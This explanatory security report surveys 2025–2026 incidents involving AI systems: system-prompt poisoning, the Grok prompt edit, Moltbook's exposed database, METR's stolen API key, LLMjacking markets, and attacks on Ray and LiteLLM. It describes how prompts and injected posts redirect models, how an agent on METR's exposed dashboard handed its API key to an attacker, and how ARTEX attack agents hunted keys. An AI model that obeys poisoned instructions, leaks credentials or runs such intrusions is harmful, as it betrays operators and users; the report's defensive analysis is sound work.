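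An attacker who edits a stored system prompt affects everyone who uses the assistant, while an instruction hidden in a document affects only the conversations in which the model reads that document. The edit doesn't require a software release, so it avoids the reviews that normally come before one. The attacker also doesn't have to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, because the model receives the new text as the operator's instructions.

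Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied what happens after such a change. Let f(s, x) be the model's response to a user's message x under the system prompt s. They call an altered prompt s′ poisoned if there is some non-empty set X of messages for which

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X

This definition is loose. X may contain a single message, and almost any edit to the prompt, including an improvement, will change the response to at least one message. Models can also give different answers to the same question by chance. In practice, a change is an attack because someone made it without permission, a condition the formula omits.

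Guo and Cai altered the system prompts of five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, and tested the models on tasks such as filtering spam and finding flaws in code. Direct instructions were highly effective in every setting they tried. When the system prompt included a claim that the code had no vulnerabilities, models missed flaws they had previously found.

False worked examples in the system prompt mainly affected the model's answers to similar questions. Examples with faulty reasoning but correct answers often misled the older GPT-3.5, but had less effect on models trained to reason step by step. Asking the model to work step by step did not protect users, and in the arithmetic test the attack failed only when the user spelled out the correct method in detail.

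The study graded each attack as highly, partly or not effective, so it gives no success rates. The models it tested are now old. The main result probably still holds, since a useful model has to follow its operator's instructions, though newer models might refuse openly harmful instructions. A consultant would find a small bias in financial estimates harder to notice than a refusal or an insult.

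CodeWall says the possible consequences include skewed advice, leaks of confidential information through Lilli's answers, and the removal of Lilli's safety rules. It also suggests that an altered prompt could make the model ignore access controls. That would work only for controls written solely in the prompt, not for checks that ordinary software makes before passing documents to the model.

An assistant's answers depend on more than its prompts. D'Angelo also mentions the rules for choosing a model and the settings for retrieving documents. CodeWall's agent found 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research that Lilli could draw on. If an intruder could edit these passages too, they could alter what Lilli told consultants about a single industry without changing any prompts.

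An unauthorised prompt change also happened at xAI. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began giving replies about race relations in South Africa that were so strange that the public noticed. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports the company's explanation that someone had bypassed the usual review and changed the system prompt to direct Grok's answer on a political topic. The case involved no reported database flaw, but it shows how widely one prompt edit can affect a chatbot's replies.

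### Preventing and detecting a changed prompt

The endpoint that saved search queries did not need to edit system prompts, but it could because its commands ran with the application's broad database permissions. OWASP recommends giving each application its own database account with only the access it needs. If Lilli's search function had used an account that could only add search records, the same injection could not have read the chats or rewritten the prompts.

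The part of Lilli that calls the model needs to read the prompts but not change them. Choda suggests reserving write access for a separate, tightly restricted account. A company could also keep its prompts with the program's source code and release both together, so that nobody could alter the live prompt through the database. This would make prompts slower to edit, and faster editing is one reason to store them in a database.

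Choda also recommends reviewing every change, keeping earlier versions, and hashing or signing the prompts. A digital signature is a code computed from the text with a secret key, which the application checks before using the prompt. An intruder who edits the text without the key can't produce a valid signature. A plain hash stored beside the prompt would offer much less protection, since the intruder could replace it with one that matches the edited text. The application must also refuse any prompt that fails the check, rather than log a warning and use it anyway.

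Other controls reveal a change after it happens. CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no log trail, but Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some companies record every change to their databases. An alert on any prompt edit made outside the normal release process would catch the kind of change CodeWall describes, unless the intruder could also switch off the alert or erase the log.

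After the Grok incident, xAI said it would publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders question changes the company makes on purpose, but it doesn't prove that the live system uses the published text, so the company still has to compare the two.

### Moltbook: a public key and missing database rules

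Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a simpler flaw a few weeks earlier. Its founder said that AI had written all the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how researchers found a database key in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Fortune (2026) reported that people could read and change the site's data without logging in.

Moltbook used Supabase, a hosted database service that allows websites to publish this kind of key, so the visible key was not a mistake in itself. The data is supposed to be protected by row-level security, database rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the public key gave access to everything.

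The database held 1.5 million API keys, one for each registered agent. Anyone who copied a key could post on Moltbook as that agent. These keys did not give access to paid AI models, but Wiz also found OpenAI keys in some of the private messages, and thieves can use or sell those. Only about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each.

Wiz reported the flaw on the evening of 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last known gap just under three hours later. The first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but outsiders could still edit posts. Wiz confirmed this by changing a live post, which is stronger evidence of write access than CodeWall published for Lilli. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same misconfiguration.

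An intruder at Moltbook could have put malicious instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read. This would have been indirect prompt injection, because the agents belonged to other people and had their own system prompts. Each agent might or might not have followed the instructions.

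## METR's stolen API key and the trade in model access

In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, often before their release. The key gave access to paid AI models, like the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages. The thief used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of model access. In August, METR (2026) published an account of the theft and of a second attack that took place in May.

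### How the attacker got the key

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managed them through a web dashboard. The researcher deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI model wrote the code and a person checked little of it. Its login check failed open, meaning that a fault silently switched it off, and anyone could use the dashboard for several days. Such a fault is hard to notice in ordinary use because an owner who is already logged in sees the same page either way.

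METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of new websites for names connected with language models or agents. Such lists exist because websites need security certificates for encrypted connections, and the companies that issue these certificates record them in public logs. A new address can therefore become public even if its owner has told nobody.

The attacker asked an agent on the dashboard for its API key, and the agent supplied it. METR mentions no hidden instructions or elaborate trick. The dashboard was meant for the researcher, so the agent had little reason to doubt that the researcher was asking. A model trained to keep secrets might have refused, but the attacker could probably have obtained the key anyway. They had also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a machine remotely, which gave them lasting access to the server and would have let them look for the API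 key themselves.

Several controls could have broken this chain:

| Step in the attack | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The researcher put a METR key on a personal server | A ban on keeping METR credentials outside METR's own systems |
| The dashboard went online | A security review before release |
| The login check failed open | Code that refuses all requests when the check breaks |
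| The agent revealed the key | A separate program that holds the key and forwards the agent's requests |
| The thief used the key from another machine | A key that works only from METR's network |
| The usage continued for three weeks | A spending cap, or an alert that reaches someone who acts on it |

METR has since tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials, introduced a review for researchers who publish applications, and added spending alerts where it can. The network restriction would have made the key useless on the thief's machine and stopped the researcher from using the key on a personal server. Keeping the key in a separate program would have helped less. The attacker could still have sent requests through the agent, but only until METR shut the server down.

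METR restricted access to its more sensitive keys, such as those for unreleased models. The researcher had no access to them, so the thief could reach only models that were already public.

### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

METR gives three reasons. First, its staff were used to heavy usage and to strange error messages, including "rate limit" errors, which a provider returns when an account sends too many requests. Many of those errors were spurious, so staff had learned to ignore them. Second, METR's usage dashboard did not show data on rate-limited requests to all users. Third, the developer had granted the credits free of charge, so METR received no bill and did not run out of budget. At the time, METR had no way to put a spending limit on a key of this type.

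All three are specific to organisations that test models on a large scale. A small company would probably have noticed much sooner from its bill. But an alert set at a fixed level would have been awkward for METR too, because a large evaluation could have triggered it as easily as a thief. A separate key for each project would make unusual use easier to spot, because a sudden rise on a key that one researcher uses for a dashboard is suspicious even when it would be normal for the organisation as a whole.

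Once staff realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the server, stopped the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. Neither METR nor Calif found any compromise beyond the single key.

### The attack in May

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most capable AI models. METR watched them use AI agents to probe its public systems. They tried stolen passwords on its login services, tried to obtain OAuth tokens, scanned newly launched services and sent staff deceptive messages. METR switched off nearly all its public services and, while it investigated, cut its staff's access to sensitive data.

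Around the same time, METR had made its own security mistake on its public website for reading transcripts of AI evaluations. The site had an endpoint that accepted read-only database queries and returned only published data by default, but a bug let visitors reach unpublished results as well. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included output from models in METR's sensitive category, which covers private models and reasoning that developers hide from ordinary users.

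An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the endpoint offline and paid a reward. The attackers had also briefly tried this endpoint, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any unpublished data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they took the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, work out which records mattered and download them, all without causing an error message.

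Like McKinsey's finding, this one depends on the quality of the logs. METR says it has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier records had gaps. METR was also lucky. It took the endpoint down during the first days of the attack, then restored it without noticing the bug, but the attackers did not try it again.

METR now runs its public applications in a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them cannot expose internal data. Had this separation been in place earlier, the bug could have exposed only data in the public environment.

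### Where the trade in stolen access came from

The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking". Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described attackers who broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a tool for building websites, and took the owner's cloud credentials. Their software could test credentials against ten AI services without asking a model a real question, because the error message alone showed whether the credentials worked. The attackers also checked whether the account kept records of prompts, apparently to avoid having their own recorded.

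Brucato found signs that they planned to sell the access through a reverse proxy, a program that sits between customers and the model provider. Customers send requests to the proxy, which forwards them using one of its stolen credentials. Because customers never see the credentials, they cannot copy one and stop paying. If an owner revokes one key, the proxy can switch to another.

The same post estimates the most that a victim could lose. Amazon's service allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute for the Claude 2 models, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. In four regions, a thief working at the limit would cost the owner

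500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This was a worst-case calculation, not a measured loss. It shows that the provider's rate limit already works as a kind of cap, but one far too high to protect most customers. In a later post, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, Sysdig reported a tenfold rise in model requests from such attacks in July 2024.

By 2026 the trade had grown into a market. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, calls the theft "token jacking" and the resellers "transfer stations". Many resellers advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and many use the same few open-source proxy programs. Their customers are often developers who want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't sell it. Unit 42 warns that a reseller may secretly substitute a worse model or search the customer's prompts for confidential data.

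Developers sometimes leave keys in shared files or published code, where thieves search for them automatically. Malicious software on a developer's computer, or a tampered software package the developer installs, can also collect them. A stolen login to a company's cloud account is more useful than a key because the thief can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts. In cases Unit 42 handled, resellers used accidentally exposed credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before the victims stopped them.

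Some resellers operate without stolen keys. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian) cites an Anthropic report of one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. These sellers break the providers' rules, but they do not necessarily leave a third party with the bill. Unit 42 argues that many resellers turn to theft because they cannot buy access at full price and sell it at a discount. It does not estimate how much of the trade depends on stolen keys, and its parent company sells products that protect keys from theft.

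A low price does not prove that access was stolen. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model, which is 95% less than the official API's price of $1.12. But anyone can download GLM and run it on rented machines, so the reseller might not have used anyone's API key.

The same article covers a clearer case, in which researchers at the security company Bitsight found a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum that runs entirely on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer enters the keys, chooses targets and sets a budget, and the owners of the keys pay for the attacks. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

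### The Gemini bill, and who pays

The best-known victim of API key theft in 2026 is a company of three developers in Mexico. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* relays a Reddit post by one of them. The company normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services, but between 11 and 12 February someone used its key to generate images and text with Gemini 3 Pro. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, the bill for 48 hours was $82,314.44, enough to bankrupt the company. The developers asked Google for relief, but it had not offered any when the news reports appeared. The account comes from the developers themselves, and how the key leaked is unknown.

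Other customers describe similar disputes with Google. One, in a forum thread titled *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, was billed $6,909 for usage on a key created during a Google training session. Google's support staff replied that they generally treat any usage as "valid usage" unless a direct error by Google caused it, and referred the case to a specialist team. The thief had sent more than a billion requests, and 99% of them failed with rate-limit errors, so the limit probably kept the bill far lower than it could have been. Monitoring for these errors could also have revealed the misuse.

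Some owners did not know their key could reach an AI model. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a Google customer reports being charged about $19,000 for use of a key created in 2018 for Google Maps, years before Gemini existed. Websites with an embedded map commonly include such a key in the code they send to every visitor, as Moltbook did with its database key. This is harmless while the key can only display maps, but if it can also call Gemini, any visitor can use Gemini at the owner's expense. Restricting the key to the Maps API would have prevented the charges.

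The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that the company Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online. It does not report how many of them had been used by thieves.

In most of these cases the owner of the key pays, at least at first, and Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering the money. METR was an exception because its credits were free. The model developer lost the computing capacity, and METR lost credits it could have used for research.

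### What a cap or an alert would have saved

The thief ran up charges of about $41,000 a day on the Mexican company's account, almost 6,900 times the usual $6 or so. That averaged $1,715 an hour, enough to use up a normal month's budget every six minutes. News reports called the bill a 455-fold increase, but they were comparing two days of the thief's spending with a normal month of the company's.

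A limit cannot prevent the theft, but it can bound the cost. If T is the spending level that triggers the limit, r the thief's rate of spending, and d the delay before the key stops working, the loss is at most

T + r × d

Suppose the developers had set a threshold of $360, twice their usual monthly bill. The thief would have reached it in less than 13 minutes. The final loss would then have depended almost entirely on the delay:

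| Protection at $360 | Delay | Maximum loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cap that works immediately | none | $360 |
| Cap based on billing data an hour old | 1 hour | $2,075 |
| Alert that someone reads the next morning | 8 hours | $14,079 |
| Alert that someone reads a day later | 24 hours | $41,517 |
| No cap or alert | until the 48 hours ended | $82,314 |

An email alert is a poor substitute for a cap. At a steady rate of spending, lowering the alert threshold from $360 to $180 would save $180, while reading the alert one hour sooner would save $1,715.

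The thief spent about $28,600 a day using METR's API key. If staff had noticed the misuse and revoked the key after one day, METR would have avoided about 95% of the loss, even without an automatic cap.

A legitimate surge in customers can trigger a cap and take the service offline. Unit 42 says many providers leave usage unlimited by default to avoid such interruptions. That default is reasonable for a large company whose product depends on the model, but not for three developers who spend $180 a month. A thief with the account's login may also be able to change the billing settings and remove the cap, though one with only an API key usually can't.

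### Stored keys, and replacing them

Companies increasingly give their provider keys to other software businesses, so the keys can leak from more places. Comet makes Opik, a platform that tests AI applications by having a second model grade their answers. Opik needs a provider key to call that second model. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises Comet's disclosure of a breach between 24 and 26 October 2026. An intruder used an API key from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces and obtained 29 of the company's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic.

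The account had no administrator rights. Comet has not explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its fix suggests that the intruder changed the address to which Opik sent them. Opik hid a saved key from view but still sent it with each request to the provider. A user who could edit the provider's address could apparently redirect those requests, including the key, to their own server. If so, Opik was a confused deputy, using its access to the key on the intruder's behalf. Comet now requires users to re-enter the key whenever they change the address, so a user who doesn't know the key can no longer redirect it.

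Comet learned of the breach from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. The provider is well placed to detect misuse because it sees every request made with a key, wherever the request comes from. Based on its access logs, including those for accounts the intruder created, Comet says the intruder did not reach customers' data or keys.

A week earlier, OpenCode, which makes a popular coding agent, had reported unauthorised access to an old system it was about to retire. The system belonged to Console, a service that stores provider keys for teams. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company linked the incident to a "large-scale distillation attack" affecting 1.4% of Console users. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, so the attackers may have wanted the keys to generate training data. After a breach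 at Braintrust, a similar business, a security executive told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse".

The usual response to a leak is key rotation, which means creating a new key, moving every program to it and revoking the old one. Deleting the exposed copy is not enough. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the makers of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, removed a file containing a leaked key in May 2026 but did not revoke the key, and an attacker used it in October. Poireault passes on advice to test the old key after rotation to confirm that the provider rejects it.

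Replacing API keys is disruptive, which helps explain why companies postpone it. After a breach, Composio (2026), whose platform connects agents to other applications, ordered customers to replace their keys and warned that any project still using an old key would stop working. Brinsa recommends giving an evaluation tool its own key, so that a company can revoke that key without interrupting the product it sells.

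Unit 42 recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly. Expiry limits the loss much as a cap does, since a thief who spends $28,600 a day can spend no more than that with a key that lasts one day. But expiry alone would have done little for METR, because the attacker had lasting access to the server and could have collected each new key as it arrived. Replacing the keys could help only after METR had shut the intruder out.

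### Keys to unreleased models

At least one group has gained unauthorised access to a frontier model that its developer had not released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group were using the model from the day Anthropic announced it.

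One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's earlier practices that had leaked from Mercor, which supplies AI training data. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials and used the model to build simple websites, not to carry out cyberattacks.

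If this account is right, the contractor's login was genuine, but the system did not check whether the contractor was authorised to use this particular model. A secret address, like a long conversation number, does not replace that check. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

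There are also reports of a more serious breach. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026) relays a story by the news site Semafor that the US government restricted exports of Mythos in June partly because of security concerns, amid reports that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. The evidence is weaker than in the Discord case, where Anthropic confirmed an investigation. David Lindner, a security executive, had told Quiroz-Gutierrez in April that if a chat group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence beyond the ease of the first breach.

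METR classifies a key as sensitive if it gives access to an unreleased model, to a model without its usual safeguards, or to a model's hidden reasoning. These keys need more protection than a key to an ordinary public model, which gives a thief only what anyone can buy. A model without safeguards could provide help that the public version refuses to give, and hidden reasoning could be valuable material for training a rival model.

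The timing of access to a model like Mythos also matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker with early access could look for the same flaws before the repairs reach users.

A spending cap offers little protection here. If a few hundred dollars of usage is enough to find one serious flaw in widely used software, the thief can stay under the cap and still cause damage far greater than the bill. Restricting who can use the model, and from which machines, matters most for these keys.

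## Ray and LiteLLM: AI server software exposed to the internet

The dashboard that leaked METR's key had a login check that broke, but some AI server software has no login check unless the operator adds one. Its developers expected it to run on a private network, where a firewall blocks outside connections and only trusted colleagues and programs can reach it.

This design is convenient because machines that share a large computing job exchange requests constantly, and an engineer can set them up without creating accounts or certificates for each one. But the network provides all of the protection. If someone gives a machine a public address, perhaps to look at its dashboard from home, the software gives anyone who connects the same access as the engineer, and no error appears because the software is working as designed.

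### Ray and its job interface

Ray is an open-source framework for running a program across a group of machines, called a cluster. Many AI systems run on it, so a Ray cluster often contains expensive graphics processors. A user sends a program to Ray's job submission API, and the cluster runs it.

The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported that this API did not require a login in the two versions it examined, so anyone who could reach it could run their own code on the cluster. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* adds that an outsider could delete other users' jobs. It rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and dates the first attacks to September 2023, a month after Bishop Fox discovered the flaw.

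Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the five flaws that researchers had reported, but it did not fix the lack of a login, which it called a design decision. Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster, so the operator has to control who can reach the cluster. It said it would add authentication later as an extra layer of protection.

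The US government's National Vulnerability Database still marks the flaw as disputed. Its entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray, according to its documentation, is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network.

### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign against publicly exposed Ray servers and named it ShadowRay. According to MITRE's record of the campaign, the attackers stole computing power and exposed sensitive data. They could run jobs on the clusters just by submitting them, without having to defeat any protection in Ray.

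Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how it turned clusters into a self-replicating botnet, a network of hijacked machines that recruits more machines by itself. The botnet mined cryptocurrency on its victims' graphics processors. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* explains that scripts on each compromised machine searched for other vulnerable clusters and attacked them in the same way. Because such a botnet finds its targets automatically, being small or obscure gives a cluster little protection.

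*AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that by January 2026 established botnets had also added the Ray flaw to their tools. Mining is a fairly mild use of this access, since an intruder who can run any code on a cluster may also be able to copy the models, training data and credentials on it.

### The maker of the default and the operator

Anyscale can reasonably blame the operators. They went against the documentation, and a firewall rule would have kept outsiders away from the job API. Ray is also designed to run submitted code, so a report that it does so can look like a complaint about the product itself.

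However, this explains only why Ray runs the code, not why it should do so without checking who sent it. Operators had few ways to impose stricter control. SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges* quotes Bishop Fox's finding that even an administrator who turned on certificate-based authentication could not give users different permissions, such as read-only access to the dashboard. A company that followed the documentation and kept Ray on an internal network still had to trust everyone on that network with the ability to run code. An attacker who infected one laptop there could then take over the cluster, which is why Chandramouli and Butcher want checks on internal requests too.

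Ray has offered token authentication since version 2.52.0, according to NVD, but operators have to turn it on. Those who expose a cluster by mistake are probably the least likely to have read about the option. If it were on by default, careful operators would spend a few minutes setting it up, and some existing installations would break when upgraded. Anyscale could limit the disruption by requiring a token only when Ray accepts connections from other machines, so people trying Ray on a laptop would notice no difference.

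In 2023 Anyscale could fairly say that operators had ignored its instructions. That argument became weaker after March 2024, when it was clear that many operators were ignoring them and that attackers were exploiting the exposed servers. A safer default protects new installations even if their operators never see a warning. Operators are still responsible for the ports they open, but Anyscale was in a better position than they were to limit the number of victims in the second campaign.

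### Why one LiteLLM database holds so many keys

Unlike Ray, LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, checks who is calling. An operator saves the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in LiteLLM's database. Each team or application receives a virtual key, which works only at the gateway. When a request arrives, LiteLLM checks the virtual key, applies any spending or rate limits, and forwards the request using the provider key.

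Virtual keys let a company give each team a budget and revoke one team's key without interrupting the others, and most staff never see a provider key. But the provider keys are still stored together in the database. Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, says in *CVE-2026-42208* that one stored record often contains an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's cloud. Clark compares the theft of such a database to the compromise of a cloud account.

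The keys can leak from places other than the database. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that a bug could copy callers' credentials into its spending logs and monitoring data in plain text. An employee allowed to see only costs and performance could have read them there.

### The April flaw in the key check

In April 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks virtual keys. Like Lilli's search endpoint, LiteLLM pasted text from a request into a database command. In LiteLLM's case the text was an ordinary value, the virtual key, so the maintainers could fix the flaw with a parameterised query.

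The flaw was especially serious because it was in the login check. LiteLLM ran the database command to decide whether to admit the caller, so an attacker did not need a valid key.

Sysdig recorded the first attempt to use the flaw 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub's global advisory database listed it on 24 April. Clark measures from that listing because many companies' automatic alerts depend on the database. But LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own page on 20 April, so an attacker watching that page had more than five days, while defenders who relied on the alerts had only the 36 hours.

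The attacker went straight to the three tables that held virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's configuration, and ignored the user and team tables. They also knew an unusual detail of LiteLLM's table names. Clark suggests that they had read the public source code or had help from a language model. The last requests looked like those of an automated tool reaching the end of its list.

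Clark reports an attempted theft. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key or create a new one, but the attacker may have obtained keys and not used them where Sysdig could see.

Clark and the maintainers give different advice to operators whose gateway was online during that period. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer recommend upgrading and reviewing the database's query history, and say the practical impact depends on the gateway's settings and the database's permissions and contents. Clark recommends treating the database as compromised and replacing every key, even without evidence of theft. Clark's advice seems safer for a gateway that strangers could reach, because many databases do not keep a full record of queries.

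LiteLLM has since begun releasing its most serious fixes through a private registry before publishing them because, it argues, attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from a public patch. This gives the registry's users time to upgrade. Everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version for longer, although attackers also know less about the flaw.

Intruders have broken into other LiteLLM servers. Microsoft (2026) describes one where they collected secrets from the running program, copied data from its database and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Microsoft thinks they probably entered through the exposed gateway. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that in June the security company Darktrace noticed a LiteLLM server contacting known mining systems after downloading a mining program. That server gave access to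 Amazon's AI models, but the activity Darktrace observed was mining, which needs only the machine's processor.

### Two tampered packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers download packages. Keeping LiteLLM off the internet would not have prevented this attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

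The malware took almost any credential it could find, including cloud logins, API keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. At that average rate, it would be downloaded about 88,000 times in 40 minutes. There were probably far fewer victims, because some of those downloads would be of older versions and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

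LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process that gave the attackers a route to its users. Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs. A company can also specify exact versions in its own programs, so that a new release is installed only when someone chooses to upgrade.

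LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with separate environments and stricter checks, but a second attack succeeded in October using the key LiteLLM had exposed in May and never revoked. Martin reports that the key opened an internal tool for running AI agents, where the attacker found an access token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. About four and a half hours after its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

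LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the October package, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. A signature shows where a package came from, not whether it is safe. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from this release. Australian police have charged two men over their alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

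### Amazon's decoys and the search for gateways

Attackers now use AI agents to look for exposed gateways. In *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026), Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reports on requests that the company's decoy servers received between 3 October and 5 November. Criminals had adopted ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI agents to test a system's security by attacking it.

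Amazon's decoys imitated servers that offer access to a language model, and attackers' agents used the decoys as their own model. An agent sends its instructions and history to the model at every step, so Amazon received these records from attacks on other systems. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes what the records contained. In one campaign, agents searched for gateways and other AI applications, took the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and put the working ones in a shared pool. The models that ran the search were then billed to the stolen keys.

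The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key that completed an API call as level 2, and a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. Keys that had been public for more than 30 days counted as low-value, presumably because their owners had revoked them or other thieves had used them up.

Most of the methods were simple. The agents tried default administrator passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key, and looked for management pages that required no login. They also looked for unfinished installations, where the first visitor can create the administrator's account. They found targets through internet scanning services and the public certificate logs that METR suspects its attacker searched. They also exploited known flaws, since fixed, in two other AI tools, Langflow and RAGFlow. A better model would not have protected any of these applications. Changing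 the default password and closing the management page to outsiders would each have stopped one of the methods.

Amazon published a second decoy result on 3 December, from an imitation tool server. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that an agent chose the tool offering cloud credentials 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions. It then took 94 actions, one every eight seconds on average. A person who has to read an alert before responding would be too late to prevent most of the damage, so the check has to refuse the request automatically.

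### What decoys can and cannot show about victims

Legitimate customers have no reason to use a decoy, so almost any activity there is suspicious, which makes decoys good evidence of what attackers want and how fast they work. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes a fake cloud credential left for thieves to find. One visitor took it and tried to use it on an Amazon AI model ten seconds later, and the same thing had happened on an earlier day from another continent. An operator who waits until the next morning to replace a leaked key is likely to be too late.

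Decoys provide much less information about victims. Their owners make them easy to find and often easy to enter, so a company can't estimate its own risk from the share of attacks that succeed against them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys, but one automated tool can produce thousands of attempts. An attacker who targets a particular company may never touch a decoy.

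Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, not from an investigation at a victim. Amazon's records are better than most evidence of this kind because they include the agents' notes on real systems. Those notes mention "hundreds of targets". But a target may be a server that an agent only scanned, and only a level 2 or 3 finding indicates a working key. Even a level 2 finding can be wrong, because the fake credential at ai.rud.is was designed to pass the first identity check and fail everything else. An agent that stopped after that check could record a decoy as a success.

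The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which intruders took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. It also describes an attack on customers of a ConnectWise backup service that gave access to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. These cases show that ARTEX has caused harm, but the FBI's summary doesn't say that either attack began with an exposed AI gateway. Microsoft's and Darktrace's cases involve real gateways but lack the same evidence of AI agents.

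### Counting exposed servers

A scanning service counts exposed servers by sending a short request to many public addresses, on the ports a product normally uses, and identifying the product from the reply. Published counts for Ray differ by a factor of about 46. CIRCL (2025), a security response centre in Luxembourg, copied an alert from The Hacker News that gives over 230,000 exposed Ray servers. Daily Security Review gives over 5,000 publicly accessible Ray nodes and attributes the figure to unnamed "security scans". Neither figure comes with a description of the scan.

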